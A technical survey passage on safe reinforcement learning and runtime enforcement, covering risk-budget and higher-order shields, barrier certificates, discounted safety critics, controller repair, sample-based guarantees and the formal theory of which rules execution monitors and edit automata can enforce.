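Shields of this kind do not necessarily make driving slower or rougher. Cano Córdoba tested a probabilistic shield on a simulated car in a car park, using 20 random arrangements of pedestrians. The scenes were set up so that the car would hit someone unless a safety system intervened. The car's average jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes, was 1.00 m/s³ with only a conventional emergency brake and 0.65 m/s³ with only the shield. Its average distance from the goal was about the same, at 13.2 metres with the brake and 12.8 with the shield, with standard deviations of around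 five metres. Using both systems left the car further from its goal, at 14.2 metres, and involved the heaviest use of the brake pedal. These differences are small relative to the variation between scenes, but there is no sign that the shield alone held the car back.

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. In a simplified version of Cano Córdoba's counterexample, an agent has two actions. One is always safe, and the other has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and otherwise returns the agent to where it started. A shield with a threshold of 10% allows the risky action because it calculates the risk as if the agent will act safely afterwards. But the shield will allow the risky action every time, and after ten attempts the probability of disaster is 65%.

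Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem with a shield that keeps track of a risk budget. Before each action, the agent assigns a new budget to every possible next state. Each new budget must be at least as large as the unavoidable risk in that state, and their average, weighted by probability, must not exceed the current budget. A disaster needs a budget of 1. If the agent in the example starts with a budget of 0.1 and takes the risky action, its new budget y′ must satisfy

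0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × y′ ≤ 0.1,

so y′ = 0. Taking the risk once uses up the whole budget, and from then on the shield allows only the safe action.

The robust shield is mainly meant to handle probabilities that nobody knows exactly. An engineer can estimate them by trying each action many times in a simulator, but a shield that treats the estimates as exact inherits their errors. The robust shield instead uses an interval for each probability and assumes the most harmful values within those ranges. The intervals can be wide when there is little data. If ten trials of an action produce no slip, a 95% confidence interval still includes slip probabilities of up to 31%. After 20,000 trials without a slip, the upper limit falls to about 0.02%.

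Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy that follows the shield keeps its total risk within the initial budget. They also prove that a shielded policy can achieve nearly as much return as the best safe policy if the intervals are narrow, the budget has some slack, and the abstraction does not merge different histories of the real system.

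The experiments covered two versions each of three environments, with three training runs per setting and between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. Shields based on single estimates often fell short of the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. Robust shields met it whenever they could be built, but with too little data the intervals were sometimes too wide to build one. Agents using robust shields also earned less reward when samples were few, but caught up as the number increased. Sampling cannot prove that an unseen transition is impossible, so the engineer must know in advance which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for each possible one. Learning the probabilities also requires trying the dangerous actions, so the method needs a simulator or existing data.

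### Rules about acceleration and jerk

A car can stop before it reaches a wall and still injure its passengers by stopping too abruptly. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) build shields for rules about speed, acceleration and jerk, which they calculate from recent positions. Speed is the difference between two positions, acceleration between two speeds, and jerk between two accelerations.

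Suppose the cart's acceleration may change by at most 1 per step. A cart that has just accelerated must then hold its speed for one step before it can brake. If it has just reached speed 3, it needs a distance of 6 to stop, instead of the 3 it would need without this limit. The shield therefore has to track the last acceleration as well as the distance and speed.

In general, if the model's states are positions, a shield for speed needs to store only the current position. A shield for acceleration needs to store two positions, and a shield for jerk needs three. Cano and colleagues prove that fewer are not always enough. In their proof, the agent sees either a 0 or a 1, passes through a corridor of identical cells, and must then repeat the number. If the shield's memory is one state too short, it no longer holds the number when the agent has to act.

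The extra memory multiplies the number of cases to examine. Cano and colleagues reduce that number by solving the rules in order, first for position, then for speed and so on, and discarding losing cases at each stage. On a grid of about 470 by 120 cells, the standard method did not finish within a minute. A method that stored one state fewer took 48 seconds and 2.5 gigabytes of memory. Solving the rules in order took 19 seconds and just under one gigabyte, because the earlier stages had eliminated about 90% of the cases. When the earlier stages eliminated nothing, solving in order was faster than the second method in one test and slower in another. On a larger grid with higher speeds, no method finished within a minute.

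### Safe but stuck

A maximally permissive shield lets the agent do nothing. If the cart is standing still at d = 10 and its policy always proposes to hold its speed, the shield will allow that forever.

Cano Córdoba shows why forcing an agent to make progress conflicts with minimal interference. Suppose an agent has two actions, a and b, and the rule is that it must take a at least once. If the agent keeps choosing b, a correct shield has to force a at some point, say at step 100. But some other agent would have taken a at step 101 anyway, so the shield overrules that agent unnecessarily. The same problem arises if the shield waits until step 200. For every correct shield, there is another that interferes less with some agent, so no shield interferes least with all of them. Adding a deadline to the rule removes the conflict, because "take a within 100 steps" is a safety property.

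Georgescu and colleagues aim for a weaker guarantee, that the agent's goals remain achievable. Their shield blocks actions that would break a safety rule and actions that would trap the agent where it could no longer reach its goals. For example, it would stop a delivery cart from entering a one-way passage with no exit. The shield does not force the agent to reach its goals, so the agent can still waste time, and the rewards have to discourage that.

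Whether the goals are achievable depends on assumptions about the environment. One test of an adaptive shield involves a mine pump, which must run after the water gets high but stay off after methane appears. The original shield was built on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. When they did, it had no action that satisfied both rules. The adaptive version detects such a failure, revises the assumption, weakens the rules if necessary and computes a new shield. Here, it weakened the pumping rule to apply only when there was no methane. Another rule, that high water must always be cleared eventually, is impossible to satisfy if the methane never goes away, so the engineers had to add an assumption that there would always be another methane-free period long enough to pump.

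Over ten training runs, agents with the adaptive shield obeyed the revised rules in every evaluation, while agents with a fixed shield based on the original assumption failed in all of them. A fixed controller built from the revised rules also obeyed them, but its average reward was −1,018, compared with −765 for the adaptive agents. The adaptive agents could improve their reward because the shield left them a choice of safe actions. However, these success rates measure compliance with revised rules that are weaker than the originals, and someone still has to judge whether the weaker rules are acceptable.

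The other test used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine picks up divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. Two comparison methods had no shield and instead trained the agent to keep its rule-breaking within a limit. These agents never ran out of oxygen, but they were so cautious that they scored far lower than the shielded agents. In the evaluation, oxygen ran out twice as fast once it reached a certain level, so the submarine could no longer reach some divers in time. The adaptive shield kept the oxygen rule and dropped the requirement to reach those divers.

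## Can a learned policy be proved safe without a shield?

To run a trained network without a shield, an engineer has to prove that the network's own actions never lead to a violation. Control engineers call this *closed-loop verification* because each action changes the state, and the new state determines the next action. Such proofs exist for many small controllers, but they often cover fewer starting states than a shield would, and retraining the network invalidates them.

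### How the safe set shrinks

For a fixed policy π, the safety operation depends only on the action that π takes:

F_π(X) = { s ∈ K : f(s, π(s), w) ∈ X for every disturbance w }.

Its greatest fixed point, the set of states from which π is safe forever, always lies inside the viability kernel.

One cart policy holds its speed when d is at least 5 and brakes otherwise. From d = 5 at speed 3, the cart holds its speed and moves to d = 2. It then brakes to speed 2, reaches d = 0, and crashes on the next step. If it had braked at once, it would have moved to d = 3 at speed 2, then to d = 2 at speed 1, and stopped there.

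| Speed | Distances in the viability kernel | Distances from which the policy is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| 1 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| 2 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 |
| 3 | 3 to 10 | 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| 4 | 6 to 10 | none |
| Total | 45 states | 38 states |

The row for speed 3 has gaps. At d = 4 the policy is already braking, and from d = 6 it reaches d = 3 with just enough room to stop, but from d = 5 it brakes one step too late. Tests at d = 4 and d = 6 would both pass without revealing the crash from d = 5.

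If safety matters only from certain starting states, a verifier can work forwards from them. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems with continuous states. The verifier encloses the starting states in boxes, computes new boxes that contain every state the system could reach by the next step, and repeats. The controller is safe forever if no box touches an unsafe state and, at some step, the new boxes all lie inside the previous step's boxes, because the system then cannot leave a region that the verifier has already checked.

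The boxes may include states that the real system never reaches, so a safe controller can fail this check. Suppose a verifier for the cart groups distances in pairs, 2 with 3, 6 with 7, and so on. A cart that starts at d = 10 with speed 3 passes 7 and 4, brakes, and stops at d = 1. Because the verifier groups 7 with 6, it must also follow a move from 6 to 3, and it groups 3 with 2. At d = 2 and speed 3 a crash is unavoidable, so the verifier warns of a crash that cannot happen. Finer boxes remove the false alarm but take longer to compute.

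### Barrier functions

For a continuous system, a formula can take the place of a list of states. A *barrier function* B assigns a number to each state. It proves that a policy π is safe if

- B(s) ≥ 0 for every starting state s;
- B(s) < 0 for every state s outside the permitted set;
- whenever B(s) ≥ 0, also B(f(s, π(s), w)) ≥ 0 for every disturbance w.

Let X be the set of states where B is zero or more. Every run starts in X, no step leaves X, and X contains only permitted states. This means X ⊆ F_π(X), so a barrier function is a coinductive certificate written as a formula.

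Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, replace the third condition with the slightly stronger requirement that B at the next state is at least γB(s), for a constant 0 < γ ≤ 1. This implies the original condition, because γB(s) cannot be negative when B(s) is not. It is also easier to use in an optimisation program, because it is a single unconditional inequality. In continuous time, where there is no next step, the usual condition is that B is increasing wherever it equals zero, so no path can cross from positive to negative values.

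For a cart that always brakes, the formula for the kernel gives a barrier function, B(d, v) = d − v(v − 1)/2, which is the distance left after an emergency stop. If the cart starts at d = 6 with speed 3, B stays at 3 and the cart stops at d = 3.

The same function does not work for the policy that holds its speed until d falls below 5. At d = 5 and speed 3, B is 2, but at the next state it is −1. A function that gives 1 to the 38 safe states and −1 to all the others does work. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) state in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* that, in general, a system is safe exactly when a certificate of this kind exists. If a search for a certificate fails, either the policy is unsafe or the search did not cover the right functions.

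A *control* barrier function proves only that each state in the set has some safe action. Abate (2025) explains in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that this action must still be computed, for example by solving an optimisation problem. A barrier function for a fixed policy avoids this step because its proof already covers the action the policy will take.

### Searching for a barrier function

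A common way to find a barrier function is to let one program guess and another check. Abate describes the loop, which researchers call counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. A learner trains a neural network to serve as B, using sampled states and a penalty for each violated condition.
2. A solver searches the whole domain for a state where a condition fails.
3. If the solver finds such a state, the learner adds it to the training data and tries again. If the solver proves that there is none, the search is over.

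For the policy that holds its speed until d falls below 5, a learner might propose the emergency-stop formula. The solver would return the state d = 5, v = 3, and the next proposal would have to account for it.

Only the solver's proof makes the result sound, because a network that meets the conditions at a million sampled states may still violate them at another. The solver checks whether the negated condition can be satisfied, meaning that B is at least zero at some state and negative one step later. If it proves that no such state exists, the condition holds at every state.

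Some solvers for nonlinear formulas can report that a slightly loosened version of the query has a solution. This neither proves nor refutes the condition being checked, because the solution may exist only in the loosened version. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the condition as unresolved, as it does after a timeout, and passes it to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A language model writes the proof but cannot change the statement, and an audit rejects proofs with gaps or extra axioms.

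A language model also proposes the barrier function and, where the system has a controller, the policy. In one problem with two state variables, it proposed B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which separates a disc of starting states from a disc of unsafe states. Solvers confirmed that the policy respected its control limits and that B had the right sign on both discs. They could not confirm that B increases everywhere on the circle where it equals zero, because that condition involves a cosine over an unbounded domain. On its third attempt, the language model proved that B increases there at a rate of at least 3/10.

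*LLM2Cert* solved 81 of 105 problems, some of which concerned stability rather than safety. It solved 63 with a single proposal per problem and no feedback. Cao and colleagues also compared it with five earlier tools on the 51 systems that at least one of those tools supports. *LLM2Cert* solved 40 of them. The earlier tools certified 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those certificates passed a check of the exact conditions. Of the other eight, four relied on loosened queries and four failed the recheck.

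A proof of this kind usually treats the policy as a function of exact real numbers, while a deployed network computes with rounded ones. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. The order of operations can also change the result, so the same network may behave differently on different hardware. These differences could matter if a policy passes its check by a very small margin.

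### How large a system can be

General solvers slow down quickly as the number of variables grows. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a faster method, which computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole box of states. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the box and tries again. Training can also tighten these bounds, which makes the network easier to verify. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) carries sets of states through the network during training, so it needs no separate verification loop. Even so, the systems verified are often small. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) outperforms an earlier method on systems with continuous random noise, but reaches only five dimensions.

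Alavi and colleagues certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000 by assuming that the systems were *monotone*, meaning that a state that starts out worse never ends up better than one that starts out better. A cart that always brakes has this property if "worse" means closer to the wall and faster. If the closest, fastest state in a box of states is safe, so are all the others, so checking that corner is enough. Under certain conditions on the boxes, the number of simulator queries grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

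Learned policies need not be monotone. For example, under the policy that holds speed until d falls below 5, a cart at d = 4 and speed 3 brakes and reaches d = 2 at speed 2. A cart at d = 5 and speed 3 does not brake and reaches d = 2 at speed 3, so it ends up worse off despite starting further from the wall. Alavi and colleagues do not test for monotonicity. They expect engineers to know in advance whether a system is monotone, for instance from its physics. They note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, though the proof then has to handle more variables.

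### Safety critics and their false solutions

An agent that learns by trial and error may have no model for a solver to examine. Researchers often train a *safety critic* instead, a network that predicts from experience whether an action leads to a failure that no later action can avoid. In the simplest version, studied by Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, b(s, a) is 1 if the action is doomed and 0 if it is safe. When s is not itself a failure, these values satisfy

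b(s, a) = the smallest value of b(s′, a′) over all actions a′,

where s′ is the state that follows. An equation like this, which relates the value of a state to the value of its successor, is a *Bellman equation*.

This equation has several solutions. One assigns the value 1 to every state and action, which is consistent because a state counts as doomed whenever all its successors do. Castellano and colleagues prove that every other solution defines a region where the agent can stay safe forever but that it cannot enter from outside. These regions are the non-empty fixed points of the safety operation F. For the cart, one is the full kernel and another is the pair of states at d = 10 with speed 0 or 1. The solution with value 1 everywhere labels every state unsafe and corresponds to the empty set.

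All these sets lie inside the viability kernel, so a critic that solves the equation exactly never treats a state outside the kernel as safe. But it may forbid nearly everything. To avoid this, Castellano and colleagues add known safe states to the training data and retrain the network until it reproduces every label that the equation implies for the collected data. In preliminary tests on an inverted pendulum, their critic outperformed a well-known earlier one. The method checks consistency only on the data, so a single error at an unvisited state can still break the invariant.

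### What discounting changes

The more common remedy gives later events less weight. This version uses a *safety margin* g(s), which is zero or more in permitted states and negative in failures. For the cart, g can be the distance d. Under a fixed policy, the worst margin on the path ahead, V(s), satisfies V(s) = min{ g(s), V(s′) }, where s′ is the next state. For a cart at rest at d = 3, s′ is the same as s, so the equation becomes V = min{3, V}. The correct answer is 3, but 0 and −100 also solve it.

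Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, build on a discounted equation that Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019. For a fixed policy without disturbances, it is

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), V(s′) },

where γ lies between 0 and 1. According to *λ-Reachability* (2026), γ can be read as the probability that the run continues for another step. For the cart at rest, the only solution is now 3. The solution is unique in general because each update shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses by at least a factor of γ. Repeated updates therefore lead to the same answer from any starting guess.

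The unique solution can have the wrong sign. From d = 5 at speed 4, a cart that always brakes passes d = 2 and d = 0 and then crashes. If the run ends there with a margin of −1, that is the true worst margin. With γ = 0.8, the discounted value of the starting state is 0.81, so the critic labels the state safe even though the cart crashes. With γ = 0.9 the value is −0.05, and with γ = 0.99 it is −0.90. The value approaches −1 as γ approaches 1, but the further in the future the crash is, the closer γ must be to 1 for the label to be correct.

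Castellano and colleagues note that practitioners often compensate by requiring a higher value before they call a state safe. This restricts exploration and still does not guarantee safety forever. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) instead constructs a discounted equation whose unique solution keeps the boundary between safe and unsafe states in the right place, but a network trained on that equation only approximates the solution.

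Rao and colleagues train one policy for both safety and performance. They prove that, for a finite number of states and γ close to 1, the learned policy keeps the agent safe once training has converged. Their experiments used neural networks on continuous control tasks with adversarial disturbances. Violations were near zero, which is a good result but weaker than the theorem's guarantee.

### Metric coinduction

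The argument that discounted updates converge has a proof rule of its own, *metric coinduction*. Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020), in *CertRL*, use it in machine-checked proofs about reinforcement learning. Let T be an update that brings any two guesses closer together by a fixed factor, and let V* be its unique fixed point. To prove that V* has some property, it is enough to show that

- at least one guess has the property;
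- T preserves the property;
- the limit of any convergent sequence of guesses with the property has it too.

If T also preserves order, it follows that any guess V with V ≤ T(V) at every state satisfies V ≤ V*.

The discounted value V* is never lower than the true worst margin V, which satisfies V(s) = min{ g(s), V(s′) }. The discounted update T replaces V(s) with a weighted average of V(s) and g(s). Because g(s) is at least as large as V(s), we have V ≤ T(V), and so V ≤ V*. An exactly computed discounted critic therefore never labels a safe state doomed, though it may label a doomed state safe, as in the example with γ = 0.8.

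*CertRL* uses metric coinduction to prove, in the proof assistant Coq, that the standard algorithms value iteration and policy iteration converge to a policy with the highest expected discounted reward. The proof covers models with finitely many states and known probabilities. In one example, a turtle on a grid collects stars and loses ten points for each red square, and a quarter of its moves go opposite to the direction it chose. The best policy may risk a red square to reach a star, because the model penalizes red squares but does not forbid them.

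Proving that a learning algorithm converges does not prove that the learned policy is safe. Metric coinduction shows that the algorithm reaches the solution of its equation, but that equation may still reward a dangerous policy. Coinductive certificates for safety, by contrast, need neither discounting nor a unique fixed point.

### Repairing a controller that fails verification

When verification fails, blocking the last action before the crash is usually too late. If the cart starts at d = 5 with speed 3 and holds its speed, no action at d = 2 or d = 0 can save it. The repair has to replace "hold" with "brake" at the starting state. This change also saves a cart that starts at d = 8 with speed 3, since it passes through d = 5 at the same speed. Four more changes, at speed 4 and distances 6 to 9, make the policy safe from all 45 states in the kernel. The other 50 entries in the policy can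 stay as they were.

Kresse and colleagues automate this procedure for controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. Their program, ReachECO, follows boxes of states forward until one of them may become unsafe. It then looks for a different action that avoids the problem. If there is none, it moves back one step at a time and looks again. Since repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, a solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all of them. ReachECO then verifies the repaired controller. Kresse and colleagues prove that every repaired controller it returns is safe for the stated period and that the procedure always stops, although it may stop without an answer.

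They tested it on three tasks:

- **Cruise control.** A car had to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe forever, in 19 seconds on average, when it knew only that collisions were unsafe. It changed about 13% of the cells. Another method trained the controllers for 200,000 further steps, and none of them became free of collisions in tests.
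- **Docking.** The proofs had to cover more than 850 steps. One controller needed no changes, one needed changes in five cells and one in 3,309, which was less than 0.001% of its cells. Before the repair, the last of these had been safe in only 76% of test runs from the starting region. Repair and verification took between 15 minutes and just over an hour.
- **Steering around obstacles.** The original controller had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed.

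The third case does not show whether the original controller was unsafe. Some of the repaired cells lay in regions that the test runs almost never visited, so the tests may have missed a rare failure, or the boxes may have produced a false alarm. After a thousand clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

Kresse and colleagues compare a repaired controller to a small shield built into the policy in advance. The repaired controller needs no separate safety component at runtime, but it depends on the same kind of model as a shield. The tests use systems with few dimensions, and long searches for a safe alternative require a lot of computation. Extending the method to larger systems remains an open problem.

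### Guarantees from samples

A worst-case proof must cover every disturbance within the stated bound, however rare. Wu and colleagues replace part of that proof with data. They assume the engineer knows which disturbances are possible and how the system responds to each, but not how likely each is. Their guarantee is *probably approximately correct*. It holds with confidence 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the samples were misleading ("probably"), and it permits a small probability of violation ("approximately").

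The argument starts from a theorem that some state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the permitted set contains a robust invariant set, which is a set that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Roughly, without such a set, some sequence of disturbances could push the system out of the permitted set from any state, and over infinite time such a sequence would eventually occur. The theorem applies to bounded permitted sets and assumes that the disturbances are independent from step to step.

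The method therefore needs a proof for all time only inside a robust invariant set S, which it finds with a barrier function. Outside S, it only has to show that the system probably reaches S before it leaves the permitted set. To do this, it looks for a second function h that is positive only in permitted states and that grows by a factor γ > 1 at each step outside S. Since h cannot exceed some maximum H, a system that starts with h at least β must reach S within

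K = ⌊log_γ(H/β)⌋ + 1 steps.

The program checks the growth condition only for sampled disturbances. With enough samples, the condition holds at each step with probability at least 1 − ε, so the system stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)^K. The number of samples needed is at least

(2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m + 1),

where m is the number of coefficients in h. For ε = 0.03, δ = 0.001 and 15 coefficients, this comes to about 1,530 samples.

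The exponent K counts only the steps before the system reaches S. In one example, an earlier method guaranteed safety for n steps with probability 0.97^n, which is below 5% after 100 steps. From one starting state, the new method guarantees safety forever with probability at least 0.94.

Wu and colleagues tested nine systems with up to six dimensions. In the six-dimensional system, the largest robust invariant set fills 6.5% of the permitted set, while the new method gives some guarantee for all of it. But many of these guarantees are weak. The guaranteed probability of safety is at least 0.8 for only 19% of the permitted set, and at least 0.5 for 73%. In most of the other systems, nearly all the states with any guarantee had one of at least 0.8. All nine systems were polynomial, and none had a neural network controller.

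A probability bound of 0.97 still permits up to 30 violations in 1,000 runs on average, which might be acceptable for a warehouse cart but not for an aircraft. The bound also assumes that disturbances in use have the same distribution as the samples and are independent from one step to the next. It no longer applies when wind comes in gusts that last for many steps, as it often does, or when an attacker chooses the worst disturbance every time. The guarantee for states inside S still holds in those cases, because it covers every disturbance within the stated limits.

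## Which rules can a runtime monitor enforce?

Shields and verified policies depend on a model that predicts where each action leads. For a language-model agent or an untrusted program, an engineer often has no such model and can only watch the actions as they happen. A gate can still enforce many rules this way, and the rules it can enforce depend largely on what it can do when the next action would break one.

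### Gates that can only stop a program

Schneider studied a gate that watches each step of a program and terminates the program if the next step would break the rule. Security researchers call this an *execution monitor*, although it can intervene and is therefore a gate. Schneider showed that it can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three steps:

1. The gate sees only the run in progress, and not what the program would have done on other inputs. The rule must therefore be one that each run obeys or breaks on its own.
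2. The gate cannot see the future. If the run so far breaks the rule, the gate has to stop it, even if a later action would have put things right, because the program might halt before taking that action. So once a run has broken the rule, every continuation must count as breaking it too.
3. The gate has to reject a run after finitely many steps, so every violation must show in a finite stretch of the run.

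A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. Liveness properties don't meet them, and neither do many rules about secrets. Whether a program leaks a password depends on whether its output would have been different with a different password, and no single run can show this. A gate can prevent such leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule that also blocks harmless messages, for example that the program sends nothing after reading the password file.

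### Security automata

Schneider describes these gates as *security automata*. A security automaton has a set of states and, for each state, a list of accepted steps and the state each step leads to. Before the program takes a step, the gate looks for it in the current state's list. If the step is there, the gate allows it and the automaton moves to the state given there; otherwise, the gate terminates the program.

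The automaton for "send no messages after reading a file" needs two states:

| Current state | Program reads a file | Program sends a message | Program does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read | Move to "File read" | Stay | Stay |
| File read | Stay | No entry, so terminate | Stay |

Suppose a program sends a message, reads a file, does a calculation and then tries to send another message. The automaton accepts the first message and stays in its current state. It moves to "File read" when the program reads the file, and stays there during the calculation. It has no entry for sending a message in that state, so the gate terminates the program before the second message is sent.

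Several automata can run side by side and enforce all their rules together, so an engineer can build a complicated rule from simple ones. Connecting the automaton to the real system is often harder. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that the definition of "send" has to cover them all.

### Enforcing a rule without predicting the program

A gate can enforce rules that no analysis can check in advance for every program. In an example from Hamlen and colleagues, a program must never write to cells 0 to 511 of a disk. Those cells are the boot sector, which holds the code that starts the computer.

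Suppose a rule forbids writes to cells below 512, and a program performs a long computation and then writes to cell 40. To judge this program in advance, an analysis has to determine whether the computation ever finishes, and because of the halting problem no algorithm can do that for all programs. A gate can enforce the rule without determining this, because it checks the cell number only when the program is about to write, and blocks the write if the number is below 512. If the computation never finishes, the program never tries to write, so there is nothing to block.

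The gate keeps the boot sector safe by checking whether the program's next step is a forbidden write. This is easy to decide, and it avoids the undecidable problem of whether an arbitrary program will ever attempt such a write.

A runtime monitor may stop a program halfway through its work and leave someone to undo what the program has already done, whereas static analysis finds the problem before the program runs. The monitor's checks also usually slow the program down.

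Hamlen and colleagues compare gates with two other ways to enforce a rule on untrusted programs. Static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable properties of programs, because it must reach the right verdict on every program in finite time. A gate can run the same analysis when a program loads, so it can enforce every decidable property that at least one program satisfies. It can also enforce some undecidable rules, such as the boot sector rule, but only if their violations are confirmable. To confirm that a program can break such a rule, an algorithm can simulate the program on every possible input for longer and longer periods.

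The remaining method is *program rewriting*, which changes the program before it runs. The rewritten program must obey the rule, and if the original already obeyed it, the rewritten program must behave the same way. A rewriter can insert a gate into the program's own code, and it can also enforce some rules that no gate can.

One such rule concerns a file whose existence must stay secret. A program obeys the rule if it behaves exactly as it would without the file. To detect a violation, a gate would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file. Running two copies side by side isn't enough, because they may behave the same overall but take different numbers of steps, and the gate might have to wait indefinitely to determine whether a difference was real. A rewriter can avoid the comparison by changing the program so that every directory listing it receives omits the file.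 Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it.

| Rule | Static analysis | Gate | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program halts within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The program never writes to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| The program behaves as if the secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| The program halts on at least one input | No | No | No |

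Rewriting cannot enforce the rule in the last row because a rewriter for it would give an algorithm for deciding which programs satisfy the rule, and no such algorithm exists. If two programs counted as equivalent only when their code was identical, rather than when they behaved the same, a rewriter could enforce no more than static analysis can.

### Intervening in time

Hamlen and colleagues showed that gates cannot enforce some rules that meet Schneider's conditions, even when an algorithm can check each finite run. Earlier researchers had thought that gates could enforce exactly the rules that met these requirements.

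Sometimes the gate's own intervention breaks the rule. "The program never terminates" is a safety property, but a gate that can only terminate programs cannot enforce it. The same gate cannot enforce "the program writes a log entry before it terminates", because if the program is about to exit without writing the entry, the gate can only terminate it, which also breaks the rule.

In other cases the gate detects the violation too late. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. A program must not use the resource after signalling that it has finished, because the service may then lend it to another program. A gate can easily detect a later use, but by then another program may be using the resource. To prevent the clash, the gate would have to block the false signal, which requires predicting whether the program will use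 the resource again. This is undecidable for arbitrary programs.

Hamlen and colleagues therefore propose a narrower class of rules for gates, those whose violations can be confirmed and that a rewriter can also enforce. The second condition accounts for the gate's own behaviour, because the rewritten program, which includes the gate, must obey the rule.

The timing problem also explains why a shield needs a model and the boot-sector gate does not. The gate can block a write just before it happens, but the cart may have to brake several steps before a crash, so its shield has to predict the crash.

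### Events that a gate can see but not stop

A gate cannot prevent some events. Schneider points out that a maximum waiting time in seconds is a safety property, but a gate cannot enforce it because stopping the program does not stop the clock. If the limit is counted in program steps instead, the gate can enforce it by stopping the program.

In 2012, Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this distinction into the theory. They separate controllable events, which a gate can prevent, from events that it can only observe, such as clock ticks and system failures. They compare two rules:

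- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- After a request, a delivery must follow within three time units.

Both rules are safety properties, but a gate can enforce only the first. When it observes a failure, it counts clock ticks and blocks logins until enough time has passed. Under the second rule, a run with a request and three ticks still complies, but a fourth tick before the delivery breaks the rule, and the gate cannot prevent that tick. The gate could avoid this violation by refusing all requests, but that would also interfere with runs that would have delivered on time.

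Basin and colleagues prove that a gate can enforce a rule if and only if three conditions hold:

- every violation happens at an event that the gate can prevent;
- an algorithm can decide whether a finite run could still continue in a way that obeys the rule;
- a run in which nothing has happened yet obeys the rule.

The theorem also assumes that an algorithm can recognise which finite runs are possible. The first condition resembles Ramadge and Wonham's requirement that no uncontrollable event can take the system outside the desired behaviour.

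An algorithm can check whether a gate can enforce a rule written as a finite automaton and, if so, construct the gate. The check is *PSPACE-complete*, which means roughly that it needs a moderate amount of memory but may take exponentially long.

No algorithm can perform this check for all rules written as pushdown automata, which have an unlimited stack as memory. One rule that needs a stack requires the system, after a failure, to undo its earlier actions in reverse order before it continues. A gate can enforce this rule if it can prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them, because a second failure may occur while the system is still undoing its actions.

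### How much a gate has to remember

Some safety properties need unlimited memory to enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, which requires a running total that can grow without limit. Schneider expects the rules people want in practice to need much less memory.

*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) studies gates that remember which events have happened but not their order. These gates can enforce "send no messages after reading a file" and several rules from the security literature. Under the Chinese Wall rule, for instance, a consultant who has seen one company's files may not open a competitor's. Another rule treats any program that has opened a network connection as a browser and then bars it from reading the user's files.

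Fong also constructed a rule that a gate with this memory cannot enforce. The rule allows only the event sequences abcd and badc, and their beginnings. After a and b, in either order, the gate stores the same set, {a, b}. It must then allow c so that abcd can continue, and d so that badc can continue. It therefore also allows abdc and bacd, which the rule forbids.

Two gates that record different information may each enforce rules that the other cannot. Java's stack inspection bases its decisions on which functions are currently running. It cannot enforce "send no messages after reading a file", because once the reading function has finished, nothing on the stack shows that it ran. It can, however, stop a program from sending a message while the reading function is running. A gate that records only which events have happened cannot do this in general, because its record is the same whether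 or not a function that finished earlier has started again.

### Holding actions back

A gate that can delay actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) models such gates as *edit automata*, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. The paper requires a gate to be *sound*, meaning the actions it lets through always obey the rule, and *transparent*, meaning it does not change the behaviour of a run that already obeys the rule.

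An edit automaton can treat a program's actions like a database transaction. It stores each action and lets the program continue as if the action had taken effect. When the stored actions form a run that obeys the rule, the automaton releases them all.

A rule might require any program that does anything to eventually perform an audit. This is a liveness property, because a program that hasn't performed the audit could still do so later. The edit automaton enforces the rule by holding back all the program's actions until the program performs the audit. If the program never does, none of its actions take effect, and a run with no actions obeys the rule.

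This method works for *renewal properties*, provided that an algorithm can check whether a finite run obeys the rule and that a run with no actions obeys it. A rule is a renewal property if an infinite run obeys it exactly when the run so far obeys it at infinitely many points. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties.

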